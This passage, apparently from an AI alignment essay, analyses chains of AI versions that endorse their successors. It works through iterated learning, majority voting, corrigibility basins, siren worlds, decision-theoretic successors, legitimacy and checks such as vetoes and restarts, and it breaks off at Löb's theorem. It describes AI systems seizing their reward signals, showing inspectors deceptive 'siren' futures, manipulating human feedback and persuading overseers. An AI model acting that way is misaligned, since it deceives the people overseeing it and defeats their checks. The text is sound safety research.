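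Perhaps we should define the seed's values as those tendencies. If cruelty repels Ruth whenever she sees it clearly, we may learn more about her from that than from her opinions on a given day. The chain would then define her values well if every version shared her tendencies, although neither she nor the designer may be able to describe them.

### What a chain of learners remembers

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves a precise result of this kind. It studies how a language changes as people learn it from one another. Each learner hears some utterances from the previous learner, infers which language they came from, and produces utterances for the next. In an endorsement chain, the languages would be views about what matters, and the utterances would be the notes each version leaves for its successor.

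The learners start with a *prior*, which gives each language a probability before they hear anything, and use Bayes' rule to update it. The prior covers everything that makes a language easier or harder to acquire, including limits on memory. By the same reasoning, a subtle value that takes a long time to explain would have a low prior, even if nobody objected to it.

The theorem applies to learners who *sample*, which means they choose each language with the probability they give it after hearing the data. As the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, regardless of which language the first learner spoke.

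To see why, write P(h) for the prior probability of language h and P(d) for the overall probability of hearing data d. Suppose one learner's language already follows the prior, so that the data she produces follow P(d). The next learner then chooses h with probability

sum over d of P(h | d) × P(d) = sum over d of P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

The first equality is Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible data from a given language add up to 1. So once the learners' languages follow the prior, they continue to follow it. The languages form a Markov chain, a sequence where each state depends only on the previous one. If every language can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle, a standard result about Markov chains shows that the distribution of languages approaches the prior from any starting language.

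The starting language enters the chain only once, so its influence fades with each learner, but the prior acts on every learner. In one of Griffiths and Kalish's examples, two languages agree on half of what people talk about, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and each learner hears one utterance. If the prior gives one language a probability of 60%, learners end up speaking it 60% of the time. By their formulas, only about 1% of the starting language's influence remains after five learners. If each learner hears more utterances, that influence fades more slowly, but the final percentage stays the same.

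The result is different if each learner *maximises*, meaning it chooses the language that seems most probable. With the same two languages and errors, maximising learners end up speaking the first language about 95% of the time. This holds for any prior between 50% and 95%, so a slight preference has the same effect as a strong one. In a larger simulation with 260 languages, only four had utterances built systematically from parts. Those four together had half the prior probability, yet no other languages appeared when learners maximised after hearing a single example.

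Each version in an endorsement chain normally names the successor it thinks best, which is closer to maximising than to sampling. A mild leaning shared by all the versions, perhaps towards tidy moral theories, could therefore become an almost unanimous conclusion.

The theorem has other conditions that an endorsement chain can violate. All the learners must have the same prior and learn the same way, each must hear only from her predecessor, and they must know how often speakers make errors. A version in an endorsement chain can choose a successor that reasons differently, which changes the prior. There must also be no *sinks*, which are languages that a chain never leaves, like the fixed points of an endorsement chain. A chain with several sinks doesn't forget its seed, because the seed affects which sink it ends up in.

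So the theorem doesn't prove that every endorsement chain loses the influence of its starting point, but it casts doubt on a design that sounds quite safe, in which a series of careful, similar people each study the previous person's notes. Griffiths and Kalish expect the same process to shape legends, religious concepts and social norms.

A designer could weaken the effect by having every version also read a fixed record written by the seed. The proof above still works if we first update the prior on that record. Suppose the versions' prior gives the seed's view a 40% probability, and they consider the record nine times as likely if that view is right as if it is wrong. Sampling versions would then hold the seed's view 86% of the time in the long run, instead of 40%.

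The record preserves the seed's mistakes too, but it gives the designer some control over the dilemma, because she can decide how reliable the versions should consider it. If they think the record is as likely to be wrong as right, it has no effect, and if they think it is infallible, they can never overrule it.

### Asking three judges

Repair would matter less if fewer steps went wrong. The third model has three judges who each err 10% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority errs 2.8% of the time (2.7% for exactly two judges erring, plus 0.1% for all three). If they all err on the same cases for the same reason, the majority still errs 10% of the time, so the two extra judges don't reduce the error rate.

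Real judges would probably be somewhere in between. Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time overall, with all three wrong together 5% of the time and their other errors independent. The majority then errs about 5.8% of the time, and adding more judges can't reduce this below 5%.

Independent judges would greatly reduce the risk in the second model. If each of three judges has a 1% chance of losing the value at each step, the chance that a majority loses it is about 0.03%. The risk over 100 steps then falls from 63% to about 3%. If the judges all make the same errors, the risk stays at 63%.

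*Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a set of research notes, traces the principle to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. The notes describe a system of language models that used voting to complete a million steps without an error, but on a task where a program could check each step. For language models that check one another's judgments, the notes identify shared errors as the main limit.

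Under Condorcet's arithmetic, majority voting increases the error rate when judges are usually wrong. If each judge errs 60% of the time, a majority of three errs 65% of the time. Voting therefore makes errors more likely on the moral questions where most people are mistaken.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano proposed a more careful form of voting for teams of AI assistants. A team can do more than one assistant can, but a single bad member may spoil its work. If each of ten assistants has a 1% chance of being bad, the team has nearly a 10% chance of containing a bad one. Ten such teams together have a 63% chance of containing at least one. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an explanation of Christiano's approach, adds that one corrupted copy can corrupt the others.

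Christiano's remedy, *reliability amplification*, takes three agents at random and lets them talk. Each proposes an action, all three vote for the proposals they approve of, and the system picks at random from those with the most votes. If each agent has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance that two or more are bad is about 0.03%. The chance of exactly one bad agent is about 3%, so most of the risk comes from groups with one bad agent.

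If the two good agents can't tell which proposal is bad, the bad one wins a third of the time, and the overall risk is about 1%, the same as with one agent. If they can reduce its chance of winning to one in ten, the overall risk falls to about 0.3%, and Christiano hoped to reduce it further by repeating the procedure. But a persuasive bad agent might win half the time, which would raise the risk to about 1.5% and make voting worse than asking one agent.

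Engineers already run important calculations three times and take the majority answer. This is harder when there are many good answers. Christiano imagines agents picking at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers can't recognise each other's as good, voting can't reduce the 1% chance of a bad answer. *Consensus sampling*, a way of combining several AI models, has a similar limit. The talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes guarantees that hold when more than half the models are good, but their strength depends on how much the good models' answers overlap. In an endorsement chain, reasonable judges may well name different successors, so their choices might rarely overlap. The speaker also has no answer for how to get good models in the first place.

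The good agents also need to be about as capable as the bad one. Two friendly humans would probably lose an argument with a malicious superintelligence, and choosing three agents instead of one triples the chance of including it. Long plans are also difficult because if the group adopts one agent's first move and that agent later fails, the others may not know how to continue. Christiano therefore wants the three to develop a shared plan that any of them could carry on.

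All this discussion leaves less time for the problem itself, so voting reduces ability somewhat. Whether enlarging a team and then voting produces a net gain depends on how much each step changes ability and risk. Suppose enlarging the team adds 5 units of ability but multiplies the risk by 10, while each vote removes 1 unit and divides the risk by 3. About 2.1 votes would cancel the extra risk, leaving a gain of 2.9 units. If each vote removed 3 units instead, the process would lose ability every time. Christiano thought a net gain was plausible but far from certain.

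### When everyone makes the same mistake

A reader pointed out that the proposal assumes a small chance of failure on every question. If an agent usually fails on a particular question, voting makes failure more likely. Christiano hoped to handle such questions with separate methods.

The same disagreement came up in an online debate about whether a large team of copies of one person would keep that person's values. A defender sketched an argument by induction. Almost no ordinary page of text could corrupt a person's values within an hour, so if each copy reads one page and works for an hour, nearly all the copies should stay sound. A critic replied that copies have to pass on what they learn, and one might have a mistaken philosophical insight and persuade the rest. If this happened by chance, running the team many times and averaging the results would remove the error. But if the person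 has a weakness for certain bad arguments, or the strange environment creates one, nearly every run will contain the same mistake.

The critic added that the team's own output is not an ordinary page of text, so if someone uses it to write the next question, the argument by induction no longer covers the second round. An endorsement chain consists almost entirely of such rounds, since each version after the seed reads what an earlier version wrote.

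In the first model, the total error depends heavily on whether the individual errors push in the same direction. Suppose c = 1, so that nobody corrects anything, and ignore the seed's original error. If each version adds an error of 0.05 in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.5 after 100 steps and 5 after 10,000. If they all push in the same direction, the total is 5 after 100 steps and 500 after 10,000.

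Christiano prefers to protect against persuasive mistakes by restricting what each copy can read. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* reports his guess that a person would probably be safe if she could only receive one of about 10^8 possible messages, and unsafe with 10^30. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, those limits allow messages of two words and about seven words. Researchers could then try to verify that no permitted message corrupts her. But people use a lot of knowledge that they can't put into words, and they can apply much of it only when they see a whole problem, so a person who reads two words at a time could hardly judge whether a way of life is good.

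A designer can also choose judges with different weaknesses. The designer has to do this early, because ten panels descended from one seed may all inherit its blind spot, even if they work differently.

### Basins of attraction

Christiano has another reason for optimism, which doesn't depend on averaging. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI system *corrigible* if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents would want their successors to share their own preferences, so an AI with a distorted idea of what a person wants would pass the distortion on. A corrigible AI wants its successors to share the *person's* preferences instead. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the person would rather it understood them better.

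In the first model, this amounts to an argument that c is below 1. Christiano compares such a series of systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, who drifts back after a small misstep, rather than someone on a balance beam, who would fall. A *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place.

We can add a basin to the first model by setting c to 0.8 when the error is below 2 and to 1.1 when it is above 2. A seed with an error of 1.9 ends at 0.25, and a seed with an error of 2.1 keeps getting worse. A chain that has settled near 0.25 is safe unless a single step adds about 1.75 or more. This supports Christiano's suggestion that designers whose chain is inside a basin can treat failures as separate events and worry less about slight drift. The second model's problem remains, because a 1% chance of a large jump at each step would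 remove 63% of chains from the basin within 100 steps.

Christiano calls his argument "not at all formal" and accepts that some small changes to an AI could still be disastrous. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) treats the basin as an abstract picture of engineers who test a system, understand its problems and design repairs. On this reading, the AI has to be corrigible so that it doesn't interfere with the engineers. An endorsement chain that serves as a definition has no engineers outside it, so its versions would have to do the engineers' work themselves.

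Dai objects that the person an AI defers to may be wrong about her own values. She might give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, or innocently try a new experience that changes her for the worse. She might also have bad preferences about how to form preferences, such as avoiding arguments against her moral beliefs or choosing advisers who agree with her. A corrigible AI could serve her faithfully and still help her entrench these mistakes. Christiano can conclude that the two of them will end up with the right values only if there is also a basin of attraction around those values. In that case, an AI that tries to learn human values directly might correct itself too, and corrigibility would have less of an advantage.

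An endorsement chain depends on the same basin, since every version decides who will judge values next. One commenter on Dai's essay thought the basin probably exists for people who are careful enough. They would look for mistakes using their best current idea of what a mistake is, and if that idea was good enough to begin with, they could remove mistakes faster than they introduced new ones. Broad principles of reasoning would help, because they are harder to get wrong than particular values, and people can see which principles work in practice. The commenter also wanted every version to aim at what people would conclude after more philosophy, because only building on the last version's best guess would result in a random walk.

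Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, because by his generous estimate only about three people were working full-time on such questions as they relate to AI. The commenter agreed that the basin may be thick in some directions and very thin in others.

A thin direction can be hard to detect. Suppose that ordinary mistakes about values follow the first model with c = 0.8, while an unwillingness to hear criticism starts at 0.001 and grows by 10% at each step. The total error falls for the first 23 steps, to 0.26, and has barely risen by the thirtieth, so researchers who stopped measuring there would think the chain was healthy. The total is 0.37 after fifty steps and 14 after a hundred. These totals are optimistic, because versions that won't listen to critics would also become worse at correcting their other mistakes.

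Some critics argue that a mind can change in so many ways that at least one of them will probably lead out of any basin of attraction. Defenders reply that training and self-modification tend to change a system in only a few of these ways. This reply is a better defence of small adjustments to a single AI than of an endorsement chain, where a version can replace a person with a program in one step.

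## Recognising a chain that has settled wrongly

A chain that has stopped changing looks the same from outside whether it reached good values or lost some on the way. In the earlier table, for example, the person with her critics and the program that maximises a survey score both endorse themselves. To tell such cases apart, a designer needs to know how chains settle wrongly and have checks that don't depend on whether the last version endorses itself.

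### Self-referential convergence

People working towards reflective equilibrium have to decide when to stop. Armstrong (2015), in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, observes that they stop when their morality is consistent and they no longer feel any urge to change it. This rule tests only the morality they hold at that moment, and Armstrong calls such a rule *self-referential*. They started from their original values and hope these will lead somewhere good, but the rule doesn't compare the result with those values. They would therefore also stop at a horrible morality if it was consistent and they didn't want to change it.

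An AI system that takes control of its reward signal and sets it to the maximum is in a similar position, because by its own measure nothing needs fixing.

Mistakes also tend to stop a chain early. Armstrong's example is someone who wants to preserve human cultures and to respect individual freedom. These values conflict when, say, a small community can keep its language alive only by requiring every child to be taught in it. Balancing them takes a lot of thought. If the person drops either value, the difficulty disappears, and someone who has stopped caring about cultures is unlikely to start again.

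A mistake that removes one of two conflicting values can end the chain, because it also removes the conflict. If both values remain, the chain continues and later versions may correct the mistake. Suppose an honest reconciliation takes 50 rounds, and each round has a 2% chance of a mistake that discards one value. About 64% of chains will lose a value, including every chain that stops by the fortieth round. A designer should therefore be suspicious when a chain quickly settles a question that careful people find hard.

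One reader objected that nobody treats self-approval as the goal, only as a condition that good values have to meet, and that one can look for values that meet it without running a process until it stops. But a definition that returns the values of the first fixed point treats self-approval as enough. A designer who accepted the objection could find several fixed points and choose among them by a standard from outside the chain, such as the seed's original values.

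### When dropping a value is a correction

Dropping a value is sometimes an improvement. Another reader imagined a morality with different rules for people of different races. Replacing these with a single set of rules improves the morality, and also makes it simpler and more consistent, just as dropping the concern for cultures did.

One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the person would have dropped the value if it had never conflicted with anything. The racial rules typically rest on false claims about the people they cover, so someone who learns the claims are false has a reason to give up the rules even if they never caused her trouble. The person who dropped her concern for cultures had no such reason, since she only wanted to end the conflict.

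Few Westerners now honour their ancestors, and this change is harder to classify. One participant in the same discussion said people stopped because the practice was burdensome and the dead don't complain about neglect. Another answered that people stopped because they no longer believe the dead are still there. The change looks like a loss if the first explanation is right, but it is a correction if the second is. Armstrong replied that a consistent person wouldn't drop a value because it was burdensome to act on. She would keep it and act on it only when that was worthwhile.

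Good changes can also fail the test. Many people once believed that a father should choose his adult daughter's husband, and gave up that belief because it conflicted with her freedom. Reflective equilibrium is supposed to work this way, with people giving up a weak conviction when it conflicts with stronger ones. So a version that fails the test may not have made a mistake, but somebody should look again at what it dropped.

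It also helps to look at what replaced the value. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong points out that physicists' concept of energy changed with relativity but kept a clear continuity with the old one. Physicists gave up the ether, yet much of the physics based on it survived in a new framework. Similarly, a person might stop valuing cultures as such and start valuing what people get from a shared way of life. She would still object to the loss of the language in most cases where she objected before. If she no longer sees anything to regret in any of those cases, the value has gone.

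This comparison needs a list of cases that the old value got right. A defender of the racial rules would include the verdicts he favours, and the comparison gives him no reason to remove them.

### Whether values should converge at all

Kaj Sotala, a commenter on Armstrong's essay, doubted that there is an endpoint to look for. He argued that if values are partly an adaptation to people's surroundings, they will keep changing as long as the surroundings do, and that no society has yet reached a final set. He suggested that people should work out what process of change they want instead of what final state they want. Another commenter proposed, as one standard for such a process, that the world should not change faster than people's opinions of it, so that at any time they are getting more or less what they want.

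Armstrong answered that inconsistent values are unstable in anything that can improve itself. Humans live with their contradictions partly because they can't rewrite their own minds. An AI could rewrite its own, and it might remove a contradiction by removing a value. Armstrong agreed that a system might instead stay uncertain about some questions, or decide that they aren't worth settling yet, but he felt that such arrangements were very unstable.

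The proposal fits endorsement chains quite well when a decision can wait or be undone, because an AI could serve people's current values and update as they change. It fits badly when the decision is permanent, such as whether to replace biological humans with digital ones, because that decision has to be based on somebody's values at some moment. Judging a process of change also requires a standard that covers more than the pace of change, since people could move slowly into a world of survey-maximising programs and approve of every step.

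### The successor of a causal decision theorist

The errors described so far have come from accidents, but a chain can also settle wrongly when every version reasons flawlessly by its own standards. Decision theory provides an unusually exact example.

In *Newcomb's problem*, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take that box alone, and otherwise nothing. You can *one-box*, by taking only the second box, or *two-box*, by taking both.

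The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a theory in which an act affects the probability of an outcome only through what the act causes. In Newcomb's problem, your choice now can't cause the predictor to have put money in the box earlier. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the box contains, so a causal decision theorist takes both. The predictor has usually predicted this, so two-boxers usually leave with $1,000, while one-boxers leave with a million.

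Suppose a computer agent that reasons this way writes its own successor at 7 a.m. If a predictor will examine the successor later, the code written at 7 will cause the prediction, so the agent writes a successor that one-boxes in such cases. If a predictor examined the original agent at 6, nothing written at 7 can change what is in the box, so the agent has the successor take both boxes and collect the extra $1,000. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this successor and adds that any further agents it creates will keep the same cut-off time.

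With a predictor that is never wrong, and that can foresee what the agent will write at seven, the payoffs are:

| Agent | Prediction before seven | Prediction after seven |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theorist with no successor | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Causal decision theorist who hands over at seven | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent that always one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

This endorsement chain changes once and then settles. The seed corrects most of what a one-boxer would call its mistake, but the exception keeps its original verdict, and no later version has a reason to remove the exception.

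Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, explain why good preferences don't prevent a chain from settling wrongly. They imagine an agent that will soon face an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because both copies would inherit the change. After the copying, it would refuse to, because it treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own. Its preferences are the same at both times, but its view of what would happen if it acted differently has changed, and it uses that view to choose a successor.

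They also give a case where the exception would cost far more than $1,000. A researcher steals the agent's original program and threatens to release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. If the agent were the kind that would rewrite itself to refuse, the researcher would work this out from the stolen program and leave it alone. But a causal agent reasons that rewriting itself now can't affect a prediction based on the stolen program. If it expects the threat anyway, refusing would cost $150 million and paying would cost $100 million. It might therefore pay as much as $49 million to make itself unable to refuse.

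### Whether the successor is wrong

Many causal decision theorists would say that the chain has ended in the right place, because the successor one-boxes where its code affects the prediction and two-boxes where it doesn't, as anyone should. On their view, one-boxers end up richer only because the predictor gives better options to people who will choose irrationally. A person in front of the boxes can't change which options she got, but she can still gain $1,000 by taking both.

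In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a rival theory that recommends one-boxing. On this theory, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If the predictor ran the same function earlier, the function's output also determines the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the theory's favour that agents who follow it do better in problems like Newcomb's.

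The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which the predictor gives the million to people disposed to two-box, so two-boxers end up rich. If wealth showed who was rational, rationality would depend on which disposition the predictor chose to reward. This is a good objection to judging a theory by one set of problems. It is less effective against the blackmail case, where the researcher favours no particular theory and only wants to know whether the agent will pay.

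The dispute is still unresolved, although *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* quotes a critic's joke that about one academic decision theorist accepts the functional theory. In a chain, a seed committed to either side would probably endorse a successor on that side, so a designer can't tell from the fixed point which seed was mistaken.

### Delegating the choice of decision theory

In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano argues that people might not need to settle such questions before building an AI. An AI that tries to bring about the best world has to work out what would happen if it took a given action, which is what the two sides disagree about. Christiano would instead have it take the action that a person would judge best after an idealised process of reflection. That person can work out the right decision theory while reflecting.

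She has to understand the consequences of an action to judge it, but Christiano thinks this is a modest demand because her reflection only needs to be as wise as the AI. If an action is good for reasons that the AI can't anticipate, those reasons couldn't have guided the AI anyway.

Soares and Fallenstein reject delegating decision theory to the AI, because a system has an incentive to get better at hitting its current target but no incentive to change the target. This point is decisive for an agent that picks its successor by causal reasoning. The person in Christiano's proposal needn't pick that way. She can read both sides, notice that she feels torn, and change her mind about what makes an action good. The chain that began with a causal decision theorist never had this option, because the seed already judged successors by which one would *cause* the best results.

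Delegation therefore works better when the seed isn't committed to an answer. But no human seed is completely neutral, and two volunteers could think about Newcomb's problem for a century and still disagree, as philosophers do. Christiano also points out that an AI has to decide how to think. It may need a principle to organise its own workings, and a score for each outward action might not supply one. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, though he wasn't convinced that delegation would fail.

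### Siren worlds

The careful volunteer could also be exploited by somebody who knows what she likes. Armstrong imagines an evil AI whose only freedom is to choose which possible futures to show to human inspectors. It describes them truthfully, and if the inspectors approve of one, it comes about. The AI would look for a future that they find irresistible and that hides enormous suffering where they won't think to look. Armstrong calls this a *siren world*, one that ranks very high on our criteria but is actually nasty. It might seem strange at first, but the inspectors might then find an answer to each of their doubts and feel they were learning what goodness is.

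If such futures are possible, an unrestricted search for whatever inspectors like best will find them, even without an evil AI or anyone else intending to deceive. The search will also find futures that hide no horrors but put all their effort into making a good impression. People in a good future would spend their time on more worthwhile things than repeatedly proving they were happy.

A critic doubted that anyone could build a siren world, because simulating a whole future convincingly might take a computer the size of a planet. Armstrong replied that a text description would be enough if the AI chose the right true details in response to people's questions. Political movements have won over whole populations with much less.

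The danger in an endorsement chain is a siren, a bad successor that outscores every honest candidate at its interview. Suppose one candidate in a million would make a good successor and one in a trillion is a siren. A version that examines ten million candidates will find about ten good ones and has only a one in 100,000 chance of meeting a siren. If it examines ten trillion, it will almost certainly meet a siren, and will choose it.

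These numbers depend on the assumption that sirens score higher than the best honest candidates, which needs an argument. If appearances could exaggerate quality by at most one point, and never understated it, the best-looking candidate would be within a point of the best. The danger arises when appearances can exaggerate quality by far more than the real differences between candidates. This is plausible when a candidate is much more intelligent than its interviewer.

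One remedy is to search less. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions produce only about 33 million possible futures, few enough that a siren is unlikely to be among them unless one of the decisions lets something design it. In *Crude measures*, Armstrong suggests choosing an option just above a threshold instead of the highest-scoring one, and requiring reasonable but not extreme scores on several different measures. Quantilizers rest on similar reasoning. With any of these methods, the version will usually miss the best honest candidate too.

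### Legitimate endorsement

Demski concludes from this kind of problem that endorsement is the wrong thing to maximise. His essay *Legitimate Deliberation* defines endorsement with probabilities. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a claim x if, for any probability p that Bob might give it, learning his opinion would lead her to expect to adopt it:

P_Alice(x | P_Bob(x) = p) = p

A person might endorse her doctor's opinions on her blood pressure but not on her marriage. Under van Fraassen's reflection principle, she should always endorse her own future opinions. Demski finds this unrealistic for people. Next year she will know less about what she ate yesterday than she does now, and she has no reason to trust what she will think when she is drunk.

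An AI could learn to predict what Alice will endorse and then search for whatever she endorses most. Demski expects such a search to find flaws in how she endorses things. He therefore proposes aiming at *legitimacy*, his word for the good reasoning that Alice is trying to recognise when she endorses something. She can be wrong about what is legitimate, just as she can be wrong about what is good.

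The difference matters for an AI that learns from people's feedback. Suppose the AI fully trusts any feedback it will ever receive, and can predict that on Wednesday people will say it should have shut down on Tuesday. It then shuts down on Tuesday. This is useful because people can in effect send advice back to their earlier selves. But the same AI could manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, and would trust their approval. Demski wants the AI to discount feedback that it obtained by manipulating people or by taking over the feedback system. If it can predict that a plan would lead to corrupted feedback, it has no reason to believe that feedback.

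In an endorsement chain, a version's choice of successor would count only if the version made it legitimately. Demski lists dozens of possible signs of good reasoning, including that separate lines of argument reach the same conclusion, the reasoning survives attempts to refute it, people had a chance to object, and nobody shaped the argument to reach a particular result. Requiring legitimacy protects a chain from corruption better than from a seed's sincere mistakes. A version that appoints a siren after one long, wonderful conversation shows almost none of the signs on Demski's list. But a causal decision theorist has reasoned validly and without being manipulated when it appoints its successor, so its choice shows most of them.

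Demski doesn't expect a simple theory of legitimacy. He hopes that people and AI systems can improve their understanding of it together, with each approximately legitimate stage correcting some of the last one's errors. This only works if a stage that is close to legitimate is also safe, and he admits that a list which rules out many kinds of manipulation but misses one could be catastrophic. One commenter added that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict and could lead to different endpoints, so appealing to legitimacy isn't a neutral way to settle disagreements. He thought people would have to use their existing ideas of legitimacy to resolve the conflicts between them. Another commenter suggested applying the rules to communication within a system, so that one part could study a manipulative argument as long as the argument didn't reach the parts that make decisions.

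### Judging the result as well as the steps

Legitimacy applies to each step, and Armstrong's *Integral versus differential ethics* shows why a designer might want to judge the result separately. In a world of a billion very happy people, adding a billion more whose lives are just worth living seems harmless, and then sharing happiness more equally seems fair. Anyone who approves of both steps and repeats them often enough arrives at a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and has to call it better than the original billion. Philosophers call this the *repugnant conclusion*.

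An endorsement chain is *differential* by design, meaning that a conclusion is accepted because each step towards it was acceptable. Someone who reasons *integrally* judges the conclusion as a whole and, if it is unacceptable, infers that at least one step was wrong. In *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*, Armstrong suggests letting overall criteria override step-by-step ones, such as self-consistency, when a process has gone too far. He accepts that this creates an arbitrary barrier, because the step it blocks is not special.

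A reader objected that if the steps and the total conflict, there is an error somewhere, and blocking a step doesn't show where it is. Armstrong replied that when values conflict, people have to choose which to give up. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest using an overall check mainly as a warning. The checks below differ in what triggers them.

### Limits on distance

A designer can limit how far the chain moves from its seed. This limit would rule out many siren successors and the survey-maximising program, whose verdicts on friendship are nothing like the seed's. It would not rule out the causal decision theorist's exception, which survives because the successor stays so close to the seed.

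A strict limit would block large changes even when they are good. A chain that began with a slave owner in 1700 might have to stop before it reached abolition. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that the future should be great on its own terms, without anyone locking in humanity's current moral opinions, and a strict limit would lock them in.

Limiting the AI's actions instead would leave more room for moral progress. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) tries to define an AI that won't change the world extensively even if its goal is dangerous. Under such a limit, the chain could reach unfamiliar values, but the AI would do little to act on them until people had examined them. This would delay large improvements, such as ending a disease, as well as large disasters.

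### A floor on complexity

If noise tends to make values simpler, a designer could require that they never become too simple. A reader of Armstrong's essay proposed that resolving an inconsistency in a morality should not make the morality less complex, so it would grow like a body of law. Armstrong had already suggested in *Crude measures* that an AI's values should be about as complex as human ones.

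Arbital's *Complexity of value* explains why excessive simplicity is a bad sign. An AI that cared only about happiness would not protect freedom, even though freedom makes people happy, because it would get more happiness from a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, which don't need freedom. A floor would catch this outcome and the person who throws away her concern for cultures.

The floor would also stop anyone from merging the two racial codes into one, even though there is a good reason for that simplification. Complexity is easy to fake, since a morality can replace its concern for friendship with an equally long list of rules about hats. Armstrong calls complexity a *crude measure*, one that works only if other features of the situation happen to make it work. He compares using such a measure to the way politicians got an atomic bomb by giving money to physicists, without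 understanding physics. The floor could work in the same way if the rest of the design already made elaborate nonsense unlikely.

### Vetoes by earlier versions

A designer could keep a copy of each version and let it reject later results. This catches slow drift, since the seed sees the whole change at once, as well as a later version that someone has corrupted. It protects poorly against a siren that can also persuade the seed. The causal decision theorist's copy would do harm by one-boxers' standards, because it would veto any successor that one-boxed on predictions made before the handover.

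Earlier versions in the chain would reject some real improvements. *Future proof ethics* gives reasons to favour the broad moral leanings of the future over those of the past, but allows that some long-term trends may be for the worse. We can easily imagine future people holding views that disgust us, but our disgust wouldn't show whether they had improved or got worse.

The problem grows with the number of copies. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good change, thirty copies will block nearly 80% of good changes. Requiring several vetoes to block a change would help. A veto could also force the later version to explain itself and wait, without letting the earlier one make the final decision. That would let more good changes through, but it would also give a persuasive later version more time to win the argument.

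### Independent runs

Several runs from the same seed can expose accidents. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of dropping cultures, a 30% chance of dropping freedom and a 40% chance of keeping both. The chance that five independent runs all drop the same value is about 0.5%, so a designer would almost always see that something had gone wrong.

However, if freedom is easier to define than culture, most errors may go in the same direction. If each run is more likely than not to drop cultures, taking the majority answer makes that loss even more likely, just as a majority vote among judges who are usually wrong is more likely to be wrong than any one of them. The causal decision theorist's runs would all agree about the exception. When a commenter proposed relying on groups, Armstrong answered that groups also converge, sometimes badly. Human groups often benefit from real discussion and a wide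 range of options, but he saw no reason to assume that groups of AI systems would.

Following the majority of runs can also discard a rare insight. If one run in ten finds an argument that the others missed, its result will look like noise. The designer could introduce the argument into the other runs and see whether their conclusions change, but the runs would then no longer be independent, and a clever bad argument could spread to all of them.

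### Restarts

Restarting from the seed removes whatever corrupted the previous attempt, unless someone copies the corruption into the notes for the next one. Restarting works well against early accidents. One of Armstrong's readers thought that people who found they were in a siren world should restart their search for values, because staying there would be worse than searching again.

But the version in charge of a siren world probably won't ask for a restart, so either someone else must decide when to restart or the restarts must follow a timetable. A timetable blocks any improvement that takes longer than the time between restarts. If it takes ninety years of practice to understand some way of life, no version in a chain that restarts every fifty years will understand it.

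Restarting until the seed likes the result creates a different problem, because it selects for results that appeal to her. Suppose 1% of runs end with a siren that always wins her approval, and the other 99% end well but are so unfamiliar that she approves of only one in twenty. If she keeps restarting until she approves, she will end up with the siren about 17% of the time. Fixing the number of runs in advance, and saving the results she dislikes so that others can examine them, would avoid this.

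## Proving that a successor can be trusted

Vetoes and restarts deal with a bad successor after somebody has appointed it. A stricter design would let a version hand over to a successor only if it can first prove that the successor's decisions will be sound. A program would check the proof, so a bad successor could not get through by charm, as it might with an interviewer.

A proof needs an exact statement, and nobody can state exactly what makes a decision good, so the proof has to concern something narrower. One example is Rawls's rule that nobody who stands to gain from a decision should make it. Under this rule, an action is *safe* if neither it nor anything it leads to lets such a person make the decision. Letting Ruth's brother settle his own loan is unsafe, and so is appointing a panel that will later appoint him. Suppose the versions are programs, and a designer has written this rule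 in a formal language that they all use.

### A judge too clever to predict

The most direct way to prove that a successor can be trusted is to work out every decision it will make and check each one. This is possible if the successor is a short written rule. It fails if the successor is cleverer than the version checking it, because a version that could work out all those decisions wouldn't need the successor. Similarly, anyone who could predict a chess champion's every move would play as well as the champion. A weaker player can still predict that the champion will beat her, because she knows that he is trying to win and how good he is at chess.

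Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call this subject *Vingean reflection*, the study of how to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than the reasoner. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't foresee in detail what smarter minds will do. Soares and Fallenstein included the subject in their research programme partly because they thought people couldn't safely leave it to AI systems.

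*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) applies a *Vingean Principle* to any proof of this kind. The proof has to work even if the earlier agent can't predict what the later one will do, so it must rely on general properties of the later agent. In an endorsement chain, the earlier agent can almost never predict what the later one will do, because each version is looking for a better judge than itself.

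### Löb's theorem

Suppose program A reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions, and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. A is considering a successor, B, that follows the same rule in the same theory but has a faster computer. B ought to be easy for A to approve.

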